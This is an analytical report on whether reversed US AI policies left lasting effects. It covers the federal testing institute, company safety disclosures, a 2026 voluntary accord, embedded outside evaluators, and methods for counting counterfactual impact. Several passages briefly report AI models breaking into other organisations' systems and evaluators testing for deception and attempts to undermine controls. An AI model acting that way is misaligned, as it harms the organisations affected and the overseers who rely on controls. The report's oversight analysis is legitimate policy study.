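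Lawmakers have considered giving the institute more funding. An early draft of the bill that became the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would authorise $20 million and write the institute's role into law. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to increase the institute's funding.

ABC News mentions departures from the institute but gives no number. Some well-known staff remained in July, including the head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer says many people consider the institute's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

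Like the chief AI officers, Christiano was already an expert before he took the post, so he owed little of his expertise to the institute. The institute gave him a government job in which he could examine models that outsiders could not. The lasting effect is the difference between what he achieved there and what he would have achieved elsewhere, which could be large or small.

#### Two directors leave

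In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the institute, then replaced him within days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an official who said the department had changed its plans while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer reports that the White House had him removed four days into the job, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic.

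His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall resigned on 20 July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that, according to a Commerce official, everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, and the Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to name a permanent head "in the coming weeks". It still had not done so by 8 November.

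These changes probably hurt the personnel channel more than a small budget does. Testing depends on people with rare skills, most of whom could earn far more at a company. A researcher who saw what happened to Burns has good reason to hesitate before leaving a leading AI company for government, especially if the White House dislikes that company.

#### Tests that few people see

In June 2026 the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models. Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials that month asking them to let the institute publish as much as possible. He supported the NSA's new role, but argued that published findings helped American researchers and that businesses had learned of security flaws in Chinese models from earlier reports.

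In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, asked the Commerce Department to explain both directors' departures and the halt in publishing. He also complained that the institute's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings about propaganda and censorship, although the institute was supposed to study both under the AI Action Plan.

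Despite the halt, NIST published a joint assessment with the British institute in July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting to hack. Perhaps officials made an exception for Chinese models, or saw little point in withholding results that British testers could publish themselves.

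On 28 October FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI had released a test of chemistry risks it had developed with the institute. On 24 November the institute asked for public comments on its draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The test and the draft help others run tests, but neither shows the public how an American company's new model performed, which was the most valuable part of the earlier reports.

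Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several flaws found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The American testers may have found little, or they may have reported their findings privately and the government preferred to keep them quiet, so it is hard to judge from these documents how productive the American institute was.

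#### A line to the White House

In a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, two former officials said the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people still working there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. Because the arrangement is informal, it may not be documented.

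Critics fear that political staff could soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money. They have a point, since the institute had little influence when it was further from the White House. It seems to have tested Mythos a few days before the administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what Mythos could do. But Transformer found that business leaders and a few senior officials largely decided the outcome, and that the tests apparently made little difference.

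A joint evaluation with Britain could help show whether the new arrangement affects the results. If both institutes tested the same American model and only the British testers reported a serious flaw, outsiders would have reason to suspect interference. A single disagreement would be weak evidence, because testers often use different methods, but repeated disagreements in the same direction would be harder to explain without interference.

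### Does the institute still count as a lasting effect?

The institute's survival is a lasting effect of the 2023 order only if the order led to its creation. That is plausible, because the institute was meant to do work that the order assigned to NIST, but Britain was founding its own institute at the same time, and the US might have followed without the order. If the institute is instead treated as a policy in its own right, its survival doesn't show that reversed policies have lasting effects, because no government has abolished it.

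If the order deserves some credit, the loss of openness since 2024 reduces the institute's value but does not eliminate it. A team that can find a dangerous flaw and tell the developer about it is still better than having no institute, even if nobody else hears of the flaw.

Some parts of the institute's work have held up better than others. It still has the skilled staff and access to models that it needs for private testing, although neither companies nor other agencies have to act on what it finds. It has mostly lost permission to publish its findings on American models, which limits what it can tell the public. Independent advice depends on staff being able to deliver bad news without risking their jobs. Burns's removal and the new reporting line make this harder, though there is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding.

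A weakened institute could even do harm if customers or legislators assume that a model is safe because the government has tested it, when the testers cannot say what they found. The risk seems modest for now because the institute is little known and members of both parties have publicly complained about its silence. The risk would grow if companies began to advertise that the government had tested their models.

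The institute may be most valuable to a future government. A president who wanted published reports again could lift the restriction in a day, whereas hiring testers and negotiating access from scratch would take months. But the staff is so small that a dozen resignations could leave a later president with little more than a name and a set of agreements. The AI Security and Innovation Act would give the institute a firmer legal basis, which might help it keep its staff.

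### What a fair comparison would need

None of these counts includes similar people who never held the posts, so the counts can't show how much the posts mattered. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of the 27 former chief AI officers now have jobs in AI, as do 19 of 27 comparable technology executives who never held the post. The difference would be only one person. With groups this small, the difference would also have a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, so even a careful comparison could easily miss a real effect.

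A larger study should be feasible. Stanford HAI's *Federal AI Leadership and Compliance* (2025) examined how 266 federal agencies carried out the requirement to appoint chief AI officers, and would give researchers a starting list. They could match each officer with a deputy or data executive of similar age, rank and experience, and compare what both were doing before 2023 and after 2025.

The best comparison group for the hiring drive may be applicants whom agencies had chosen for AI posts but who lost their offers when President Trump froze federal hiring on 20 January 2025. They would resemble the people hired a few months earlier, except that they gained no experience in the job. If the people who did start now do more useful work on AI, the hiring drive probably deserves some of the credit. There may be too few applicants who lost offers to give a clear answer, and researchers would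 need personnel records that agencies do not normally release.

Employment records would still miss much of former officials' influence. An official who left for a bank might spend an afternoon advising a state legislator on how to word a testing law. That advice could affect policy more than another person's five years in a job with "AI" in the title. Interviewing the people who drafted later rules would help researchers find such cases, provided they let the drafters say whom they had consulted before suggesting any names themselves.

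## Whether AI companies kept disclosing safety information

If early AI policies led people to expect openness from developers, that expectation should have kept companies publishing safety information after President Trump revoked the 2023 order, even where no law required it. Some companies did keep publishing, but most scored lower on the main index of AI transparency in 2025 than in 2024, partly because researchers had made the test harder. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators much closer access in the autumn of 2026, but that summer's hacking incidents explain the change better than the revoked order does.

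The order required little public disclosure, since developers reported confidentially to the Commerce Department. Companies promised to publish information in voluntary commitments to the White House, which the first companies made three months before the order. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody revoked these commitments when the order ended. A company that still publishes may therefore be keeping a current commitment, which would not show that habits outlast a policy.

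### What companies promised to publish

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. Most of the commitments concerned conduct, such as red-teaming models, guarding their weights, sharing information about risks with governments and other companies, and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only the sixth was a promise to publish, and it covered each model's abilities and limits, its suitable and unsuitable uses, and the results of safety evaluations.

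The first version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company could release a slightly weaker model without having to report on it. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to check whether they did.

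The second set of commitments came from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to explain what they would do if a model reached one, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the thresholds. They also agreed to publish these plans as "safety frameworks". By November 2025, eight of the twenty had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

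*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Those three companies would probably have kept publishing safety information without the summit. The summit may have made more difference to companies that did not yet have a framework.

Publishing a framework can also reveal less than it seems. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published since the Seoul summit against 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for readers to predict what a company would do or check afterwards whether it had done it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), few outsiders have assessed whether companies follow their frameworks, partly because there are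 no standard audits.

### Conduct before the revocation

Wang and colleagues split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen companies on them. A company earned a point only if its public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%.

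These figures measure companies' conduct only roughly. Companies that made no image or audio models automatically earned the points for labelling AI-generated images and audio, which raised the average. Other scores may be too low, because a company could keep most of the commitments without publishing any evidence. For example, eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, but some of them may have had good security they preferred not to describe. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time before discussing their differences.

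All sixteen companies described what their models could do, which helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their 2024 agreements with the testing institute.

The researchers used only evidence available by 31 December 2024, three weeks before the revocation, so their study is a good baseline but doesn't cover what happened afterwards. Repeating it with the same indicators would be one of the easiest ways to test the advocates' claim, especially if researchers focused on the seven indicators about public reporting.

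At least one score would probably have risen since. Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed agreements with the testing institute in May 2026, which would presumably earn both companies the point for sharing information with the government. But they signed a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the improvement is weak evidence that a habit from 2023 lasted. The agreements also did little for the public, because in June the administration stopped the institute from publishing its assessments of models.

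### The transparency index before, during and after the order

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities produce, has scores from before and after the revocation. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build a model, what the model can do, and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025. The December 2025 edition is the latest on the project's website (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025).

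Each edition covered a different group of companies. The table shows the six that appear in all three.

| Company | 2023, before the order | 2024, while it was in force | 2025, after the revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 36 | 54 | 43 |

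The researchers changed their method for each new edition, so changes in the scores are not enough to conclude that the order made companies more open or that its revocation made them more secretive. In 2023 they searched for information that companies had already made public. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and companies used these to reveal new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of the rise in scores in 2024 came from this change.

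The researchers then replaced or rewrote most of the indicators for 2025. Nine stayed the same, 36 were based on old ones, and 55 were new. Some became stricter. A company could once earn a point for loosely describing its model's abilities, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have.

The number of companies that wrote their own reports also fell, from fourteen in 2024 to seven in 2025, so the researchers compiled reports for another six, including Anthropic. Those six scored about half as high as the companies that wrote their own. Some of that gap reflects information the researchers could not find. But a company that refuses to write a report is also becoming less open, so correcting for the whole gap would hide part of the decline.

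#### Declines that the new method cannot explain

Some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed a year earlier. AI21 Labs no longer gave the size of its training data or the computing power and energy it had used. OpenAI said much less about how it enforced its rules on acceptable use. Meta released its Llama 4 model without a technical report and no longer listed the kinds of behaviour it had trained the model to avoid.

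Wan and colleagues link these losses to the field's change from a research discipline into a commercial market. That would explain why so many of them concern training data and computing power, which competitors would like to know about. The 2023 order never required companies to publish this information, so the losses are weak evidence of whether revoking the order mattered.

The indicators on risk are more relevant. Only four of the thirteen companies in the 2025 edition earned the point for evaluating their main model's risks before release and publishing the results at release. Three of them (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) were among the six companies that had signed the White House commitments. The fourth, AI21 Labs, was one of the seven that had not. The commitments may have helped, or companies that already tested carefully may have been more willing to sign. Amazon, Google and Meta did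 not earn the point, even though they had promised in 2023 to publish safety evaluations. However, a company that published its results late would also have missed the point.

If the commitments had created a lasting expectation, signatories' overall scores should also have held up better than other companies' scores. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. The six signatories lost about 4 points on average, and the three others lost 10. But one signatory, IBM, gained 31 points, and the other five lost about 11 on average. Because the signatories' smaller average loss depends on IBM, it is not much evidence of a norm.

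Disclosure did improve on how companies protect their model weights from theft. Eight of the thirteen companies described their protections, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so for the first time because they were asked to for the index. Persistent questions from outsiders can apparently make a company more open without government involvement, at least when answering is not much of a burden.

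### New laws and commercial motives

Much of 2025 was a fairly clean test of whether companies would keep disclosing safety information out of habit, because the 2023 order had been revoked and few new duties had replaced it. The EU's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but penalties did not begin for another year. Wan and colleagues think EU law had little effect on companies' 2025 scores, partly because it requires little public disclosure. The main exception is a summary of each model's training data, so they expect scores for openness about data to improve in later editions.

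Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks. If one of these companies published a framework in 2024 and updated it in 2026, the framework is no longer evidence that the company discloses out of habit, because withdrawing it would now break the law. The White House commitments were meant to last only until regulation covered the same issues, so a company could argue that the new laws have replaced parts of them.

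Companies also have business reasons to disclose. The three highest scorers in 2025 were IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which mainly sell to other businesses. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know how the developer trained and tested the model, which people using a chatbot at home rarely ask.

Companies have more commercial reason to publish tests of what their models can do than tests of their risks. Twelve of the thirteen companies published capability tests, while four published risk tests at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose a company to lawsuits. If so, safety information is what companies have most reason to stop publishing once a government stops asking for it.

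### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new voluntary agreement. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors to check that the controls worked, and have a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

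The accord differs a good deal in content from the 2023 commitments, though it looks like their successor. Both are sets of voluntary promises that companies made at the White House, and five of the accord's six companies had signed the earlier set. The sixth, xAI, had signed the Seoul commitments.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Seven at first, sixteen in the end | Six |
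| Publication | Reports on models' abilities, limits and safety tests | None among the steps that reporters described |
| Outsiders' work | Red-teaming models and reporting flaws | Auditing companies' controls |
| Company boards | No role | A committee evaluates the auditors' reports |
| Checks on whether companies comply | None | Independent auditors |
| Future law | Commitments last until regulation covers the same issues | Suggests that the steps could become law |

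Wang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 commitments because nobody checked whether companies kept them. Independent auditors could partly fix this, although an auditor who reports only to the board does not help the public. The accord may reflect lessons from the earlier failure, but it had a more obvious model in American public companies, which already have internal controls over their accounts, an outside auditor and a board committee that deals with the auditor. Someone could have adapted this arrangement to AI without having read the 2023 commitments.

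In the accord, companies also promised to work to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). This clearly responds to events that summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A poll taken less than two weeks before the signing found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and congressional elections were five weeks away.

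So the accord seems to be mainly a response to the incidents, in a form that the White House and most of the companies had used before. The 2023 commitments could have made that form easier to choose, but a president who wants to look active without new legislation can invite chief executives to sign an agreement even without a precedent.

It is uncertain how much the accord will change. Rugaber and colleagues note that companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Policing each other could work if companies gain from exposing their rivals' failures, but they may also prefer to stay quiet, because a scandal at one company can lead to rules for all of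 them.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The biggest recent change in openness is in who may look inside a company. Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model shortly before its release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face hack, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

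In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge, including Amodei's comparison with government supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as a response to Anthropic's pledge. Both companies therefore made their pledges more than two weeks before they signed the accord.

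#### What Anthropic allowed

Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving this access to staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions the company's September pledge and the accord. The company says it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help competitors or people with bad intentions. Evaluators can examine the secret material and publish their conclusions.

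METR published its first results under this arrangement in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds. The public would probably not have learned of this disagreement if outsiders had not seen Anthropic's private data.

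In a second publication, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses the deletions and says Anthropic made them to avoid helping other developers. Readers can therefore tell how much evidence is missing, but they have to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

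Gyges doubts that METR's word is reliable enough. Some METR staff have close friends at AI companies, METR shares a building with people who work for those companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR itself discloses the first two facts. It has also disagreed with Anthropic publicly, which is some evidence that it isn't too close to the company, but the disagreement was fairly mild. A finding that delayed a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

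#### What OpenAI allowed

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with the research organisations Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce has six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

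This is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

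Mowshowitz notices that OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the accord and does not mention Altman's stronger promise. If he is right that OpenAI is falling back on the weaker commitment, the accord gave the company a respectable reason to do less than it had promised. Governments that collect voluntary promises may sometimes lower the standard in this way. Still, Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to have one.

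### Habit, law and pressure

Pressure explains the timing of the new access better than habit or law does. Anthropic and OpenAI made their pledges within weeks of admitting that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI made its pledge after Anthropic, its main rival. This resembles the example of six companies that each publish because silence looks worse when the others publish, though here the first company acted without a law requiring it to.

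But the trend began before the incidents. In February and March 2026, before Mythos was announced, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their best internal models for a trial assessment, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. Companies had also promised in 2023 to let outsiders red-team their models, and some of their working relationships with evaluators may date from then. If so, the 2023 commitments made it easier to respond to the incidents quickly. The 2023 order deserves less credit because it did not require companies to give outsiders access.

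The evidence that companies kept disclosing out of habit is weaker. No company clearly continued a burdensome disclosure that it had started because of a policy that was later reversed. OpenAI still published risk evaluations in 2025, but it had published some with GPT-4 in March 2023, before either the commitments or the order. The companies that first wrote safety frameworks after Seoul are a closer example, but they were keeping a promise that no government had revoked.

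Law now accounts for more of what companies publish, and it may soon influence more of what they do voluntarily. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) tells companies to expect questions from Congress about how they test their models. It also advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that any they make match what they tell legislators and regulators. Companies that fear having their promises quoted at a hearing may keep them more faithfully or promise less.

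OpenAI's programme will soon offer a better test of whether the practice has become a habit. Transluce's six weeks of access and Apollo's four months will both end by the spring of 2027 unless OpenAI extends them. If OpenAI renews or widens the access after public attention has moved on, without a law requiring it, that would suggest the practice has become normal. But the new Congress may keep up the pressure throughout 2027, which would make even a renewal hard to interpret.

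## How to count lasting effects in an impact estimate

To compare a campaign for a policy that the next government could repeal with other uses of the money, a funder needs to estimate what the policy would leave behind. Charity evaluators face a similar problem when they ask what a donation achieved. Most start from *counterfactual impact*. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on where to give, defines this in *How we think about charity evaluation* as the difference between the world in which someone acted and the world in which they did not.

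An impact estimate can shrink a great deal after subtracting what would have happened anyway. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge 10% of their income to charity. Its *2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* estimates that the average pledger gives $100,000 before retiring, but the group credits itself with only about $15,000 per pledge. Part of the reduction comes from other discounts, for donations that arrive late or go to less effective charities.

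### The formula and an example

The value of a reversed policy is what it achieved while in force plus its residual value:

total value = (value per year × years in force) + the sum, over later outcomes, of (probability with the policy − probability without it) × worth of the outcome

"With the policy" means that it was adopted and later reversed, and "without it" means that no government ever adopted it. Harmful outcomes have negative worth. The residual value is zero if the policy changed no later outcome.

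Suppose a policy worth 10 units a year lasts 1.25 years (these figures are invented). It makes a useful later programme somewhat more likely, but also makes a harmful backlash more likely.

| | Probability with the policy | Probability without it | Worth | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in force for 1.25 years | | | 10 a year | 12.5 |
| Later programme | 0.60 | 0.50 | 40 | 4 |
| Backlash | 0.15 | 0.10 | −30 | −1.5 |
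| Total | | | | 15 |

The residual value is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 units, or a sixth of the total. An advocate who credited the policy with the whole programme would claim 40 units.

The result depends a lot on how likely the programme was without the policy. If that probability were 0.30 instead of 0.50, the policy would have raised it by 0.30, adding 0.30 × 40 = 12 units through the programme, and the residual value would be 10.5. If it were above about 0.56, the backlash would outweigh the benefit and the residual value would be negative. An evaluator who cannot decide between 0.50 and 0.30 can weight the two residual values by how likely each probability is to be right. If they think 0.50 is four times as likely, they would get 0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 10.5 = 4.1.

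These probabilities apply before anyone knows whether the programme will arrive. Suppose it does arrive, and that the policy could only have helped it. Of every 100 governments in this position, 60 would get the programme, and 50 of those would have got it without the policy. The chance that the policy made the difference is therefore 10 in 60, so the policy gets credit for about 6.7 of the programme's 40 units. It gets no credit in the 40 cases where no programme arrives, so the average over all 100 is again 4. An evaluator who studies only the successes will credit the policy with 6.7 units every time and overstate the average effect of such policies.

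#### When the policy only changes the timing or the design

A policy may bring forward a programme that would have started anyway. Suppose the programme is worth 8 units a year until a fixed date when new technology makes it obsolete. Starting it nine months sooner adds 0.75 × 8 = 6 units. In the example above, this gain applies only to the 50% of cases in which the programme would have started without the policy, so it adds 3 units on average and raises the residual value from 2.5 to 5.5.

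The gain is smaller if the programme would run for five years whenever it started, because starting nine months earlier would also mean ending nine months earlier. The earlier start could even be a loss if the models released in the nine months lost at the end are more dangerous than those released in the nine months gained.

Evaluators need to attach a date to each outcome. A programme might have a 60% chance of existing by the end of 2026 with the policy and 50% without it, but a 90% chance by 2030 either way. The policy would then mostly make the programme start sooner, so crediting it with a tenth of the programme's full value, based on the 2026 gap, would overstate its effect.

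If a policy changes only what a later law contains, as the 2023 order may have done with the computing threshold in SB 53, the estimate should count the difference in value between the law as passed and the law that would have passed without the policy. That difference is negative if the policy made the law worse.

### Counterfactual impact and shared credit

Suppose four groups campaigned for the policy in the example, and it would have failed if any one of them had stayed out. Each group can truthfully claim a counterfactual impact of 15 units, the policy's full value. A funder reviewing all four grants might add these claims together and get 60 units, but that would be a mistake, because each claim compares the real world with a different imaginary one.

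Counterfactual impacts can also add up to less than the total impact. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero.

Sempere prefers to divide credit with the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory whose shares always add up to the total. Each contributor's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken across every order in which the contributors could have joined. Newton and Leibniz get half the credit each, and the four groups get 3.75 units each.

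The method can also divide credit between a reversed policy and later work. Suppose the 40-unit programme has a 60% chance of happening with both an earlier policy and a later campaign, 50% with only the campaign, 40% with only the policy, and 35% with neither. The expected values are 24, 20, 16 and 14 units, so the policy and the campaign together add 10. Removing only the policy would lose 4 units and removing only the campaign would lose 8, so crediting each with its loss would give a total of 12, which is 2 too many. The Shapley value instead averages what each adds when it comes first and when it comes last. The policy adds 2 or 4 units, for an average of 3, and the campaign adds 6 or 8, for an average of 7, so the shares add up to 10.

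#### Which to use

Dividing credit fairly, as the Shapley value does, can mislead a funder deciding what to do next. Suppose a funder can either join a campaign for a testing law worth 40 units, which another funder will pay for in full anyway, or train officials, which is worth 10 units and which nobody else will fund. Joining the campaign achieves nothing new but has a Shapley value of 20, because either funder could have paid for it. Training the officials has a Shapley value of only 10, so a funder who maximised Shapley value would wrongly choose the campaign.

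Sempere argues informally that if everyone maximised their Shapley value per dollar, they would together do the most good possible. The two funders are a counterexample, because each would be credited with 20 for backing the law and only 10 for switching to the training. Both would therefore back the law, and nobody would train the officials.

Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove that the problem is not limited to the Shapley value. They consider rules for dividing credit when someone can produce a result in several ways, and they set three conditions. The shares must add up to the value of the result, people who could contribute nothing under any option must get nothing, and overlapping contributions must not earn extra credit. Any rule that meets all three will sometimes reward the person for choosing a worse option.

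In the proof, someone can either produce a poor result alone and get all the credit, or get a much better result that depends entirely on another person's work and receive no credit. An official who wants credit for a new AI law has the same incentive to write new definitions even when a repealed policy already contains better ones. Dropping the condition about overlap removes the conflict, but many different rules then satisfy the remaining conditions, which give no basis for choosing among them.

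Counterfactual impact can also mislead people who each calculate it separately. In another of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. A joint project needs both donations and produces 15 units of value, while two separate projects would produce 10 units each. If both already back the joint project, each calculates that leaving would lose 15 units and gain only 10. Both therefore stay, and they produce 15 units instead of 20. They could avoid this by comparing their options together. AI policy funders could likewise compare combined portfolios before each decides on its own grants.

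Counterfactual impact is the right measure of a reversed policy's lasting value. Shared credit may still be useful for thanking people or judging their track records, as long as nobody uses it as an estimate of what the policy changed.

### Adding up the four channels

A reversed policy can have lasting effects through the Overton window, templates and precedent, personnel, and expectations of transparency. Several of these channels can contribute to the same outcome, so an evaluator who estimates the four effects separately and adds them may count that outcome more than once.

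*Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) provides useful terms for counting lasting effects. Causes are *redundant* if any one of them is enough to affect the outcome, and *synergistic* if they have to act together. A *unique* effect belongs to one cause alone.

In the worked example, the old policy raised the chance of a new programme by 10 percentage points, worth 4 units. Suppose it did so by leaving behind a tested procedure and officials who knew how to use it. Together, these two channels are worth 4 units, but adding up the losses from removing each one can give a different total. If neither worked without the other, removing either would lose all 4 units, and the sum would be 8. If either was enough alone, removing just one would lose nothing, and the sum would be zero.

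Health charities have the same difficulty when they protect the same people in different ways. *Malaria bednet and medicine overlap*, a post on an effective altruism forum, warns that evaluators can overestimate or underestimate the lives saved if they misjudge how two malaria programmes overlap. Suppose bednets and preventive medicine would each prevent half the malaria deaths in a district if used alone. Together they might prevent 50% of deaths if both save the same people, 75% if they work independently, or 100% if each saves the people the other misses.

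The safest method is to make one entry for each outcome and estimate how likely that outcome would have been if the policy had left nothing behind through any channel. Evidence about particular channels can inform that estimate but does not add entries. For example, a new testing programme that uses both staff and wording from the old policy counts as one entry.

Evaluators can also count an effect twice when one policy copies another. For example, SB 53 probably took its computing threshold from the order, and a federal bill then probably took it from SB 53. If the estimated value of SB 53 already includes its influence on Congress, evaluators should not count that influence again under the federal bill.

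Personnel estimates can also miss losses elsewhere. Center for Global Development's *The Case for Counterfactual Thinking in Nonprofit Fundraising* (2025) asks how much new good a charity creates by winning a grant, and how much just moves from one capable organisation to another. When a hiring drive brings a good engineer into government from a university safety laboratory, the laboratory loses an engineer, and the evaluator has to subtract that loss.

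### Checks against hindsight

Someone who already knows what happened can easily choose probabilities that make an old policy look important. The problem is worse if, as sceptics argue, a later policy has many causes, because there is usually some plausible route from the old policy to the new one. Process tracing can rule out some of these routes afterwards, but several precautions work better if taken before the repeal.

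#### Indicators named in advance

Supporters of the 2023 order had about eleven weeks between Trump's election and his inauguration to write down dated predictions of what would last. Useful predictions might have covered how many agencies would have a chief AI officer a year later, which companies would still publish safety tests at release, and which phrases from the order would appear in new laws. AALEP's *Public Policy Advocacy Assessment Framework*, from a European association of policy advocates, similarly recommends comparing a campaign's final outcome with what its organisers expected at the start.

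Supporters of newer policies can still do this. A future president could revoke the June 2026 order on model testing as easily as President Trump revoked its predecessor, so the order's supporters could publish their list now. The list should include signs of harm, such as companies becoming less willing to share models after a reversal.

#### Records of failures

Funders can avoid remembering only the successes if they keep a list of every policy they supported and add each reversal and what followed.

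After a bad year for climate funders, the Founders Pledge report *Robust to Risk* (Ackva, Yang and colleagues, November 2025) listed three failures of the climate community. It had invested too little outside its "progressive bubble", taken the wrong side in crucial policy fights, and overestimated support for climate policy. This list helps in judging residual value, because overestimating public support would probably have inflated forecasts of what would survive a change of government.

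#### Outside evaluators

In November 2020 the British government announced that it would cut foreign aid from 0.7% to 0.5% of national income, and a group of volunteers helped people write to their members of Parliament in protest. The volunteers later modelled the campaign's cost-effectiveness themselves in *The 0.7% campaign appears higher impact than we expected*. They warned that the most favourable interpretation was "naive", and their conclusion may be right, but the same result would be more credible from someone who had not run the campaign.

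Outsiders should choose which outcomes to examine as well as check the arithmetic, because a list supplied by the policy's campaigners may leave out the backlash. Founders Pledge has internal and external reviewers look for flaws in its research before it recommends a grant. A former official who opposed the reversed policy might be a good reviewer, because an opponent who admits borrowing from it has little reason to exaggerate its influence.

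#### Forecasts with and without the policy

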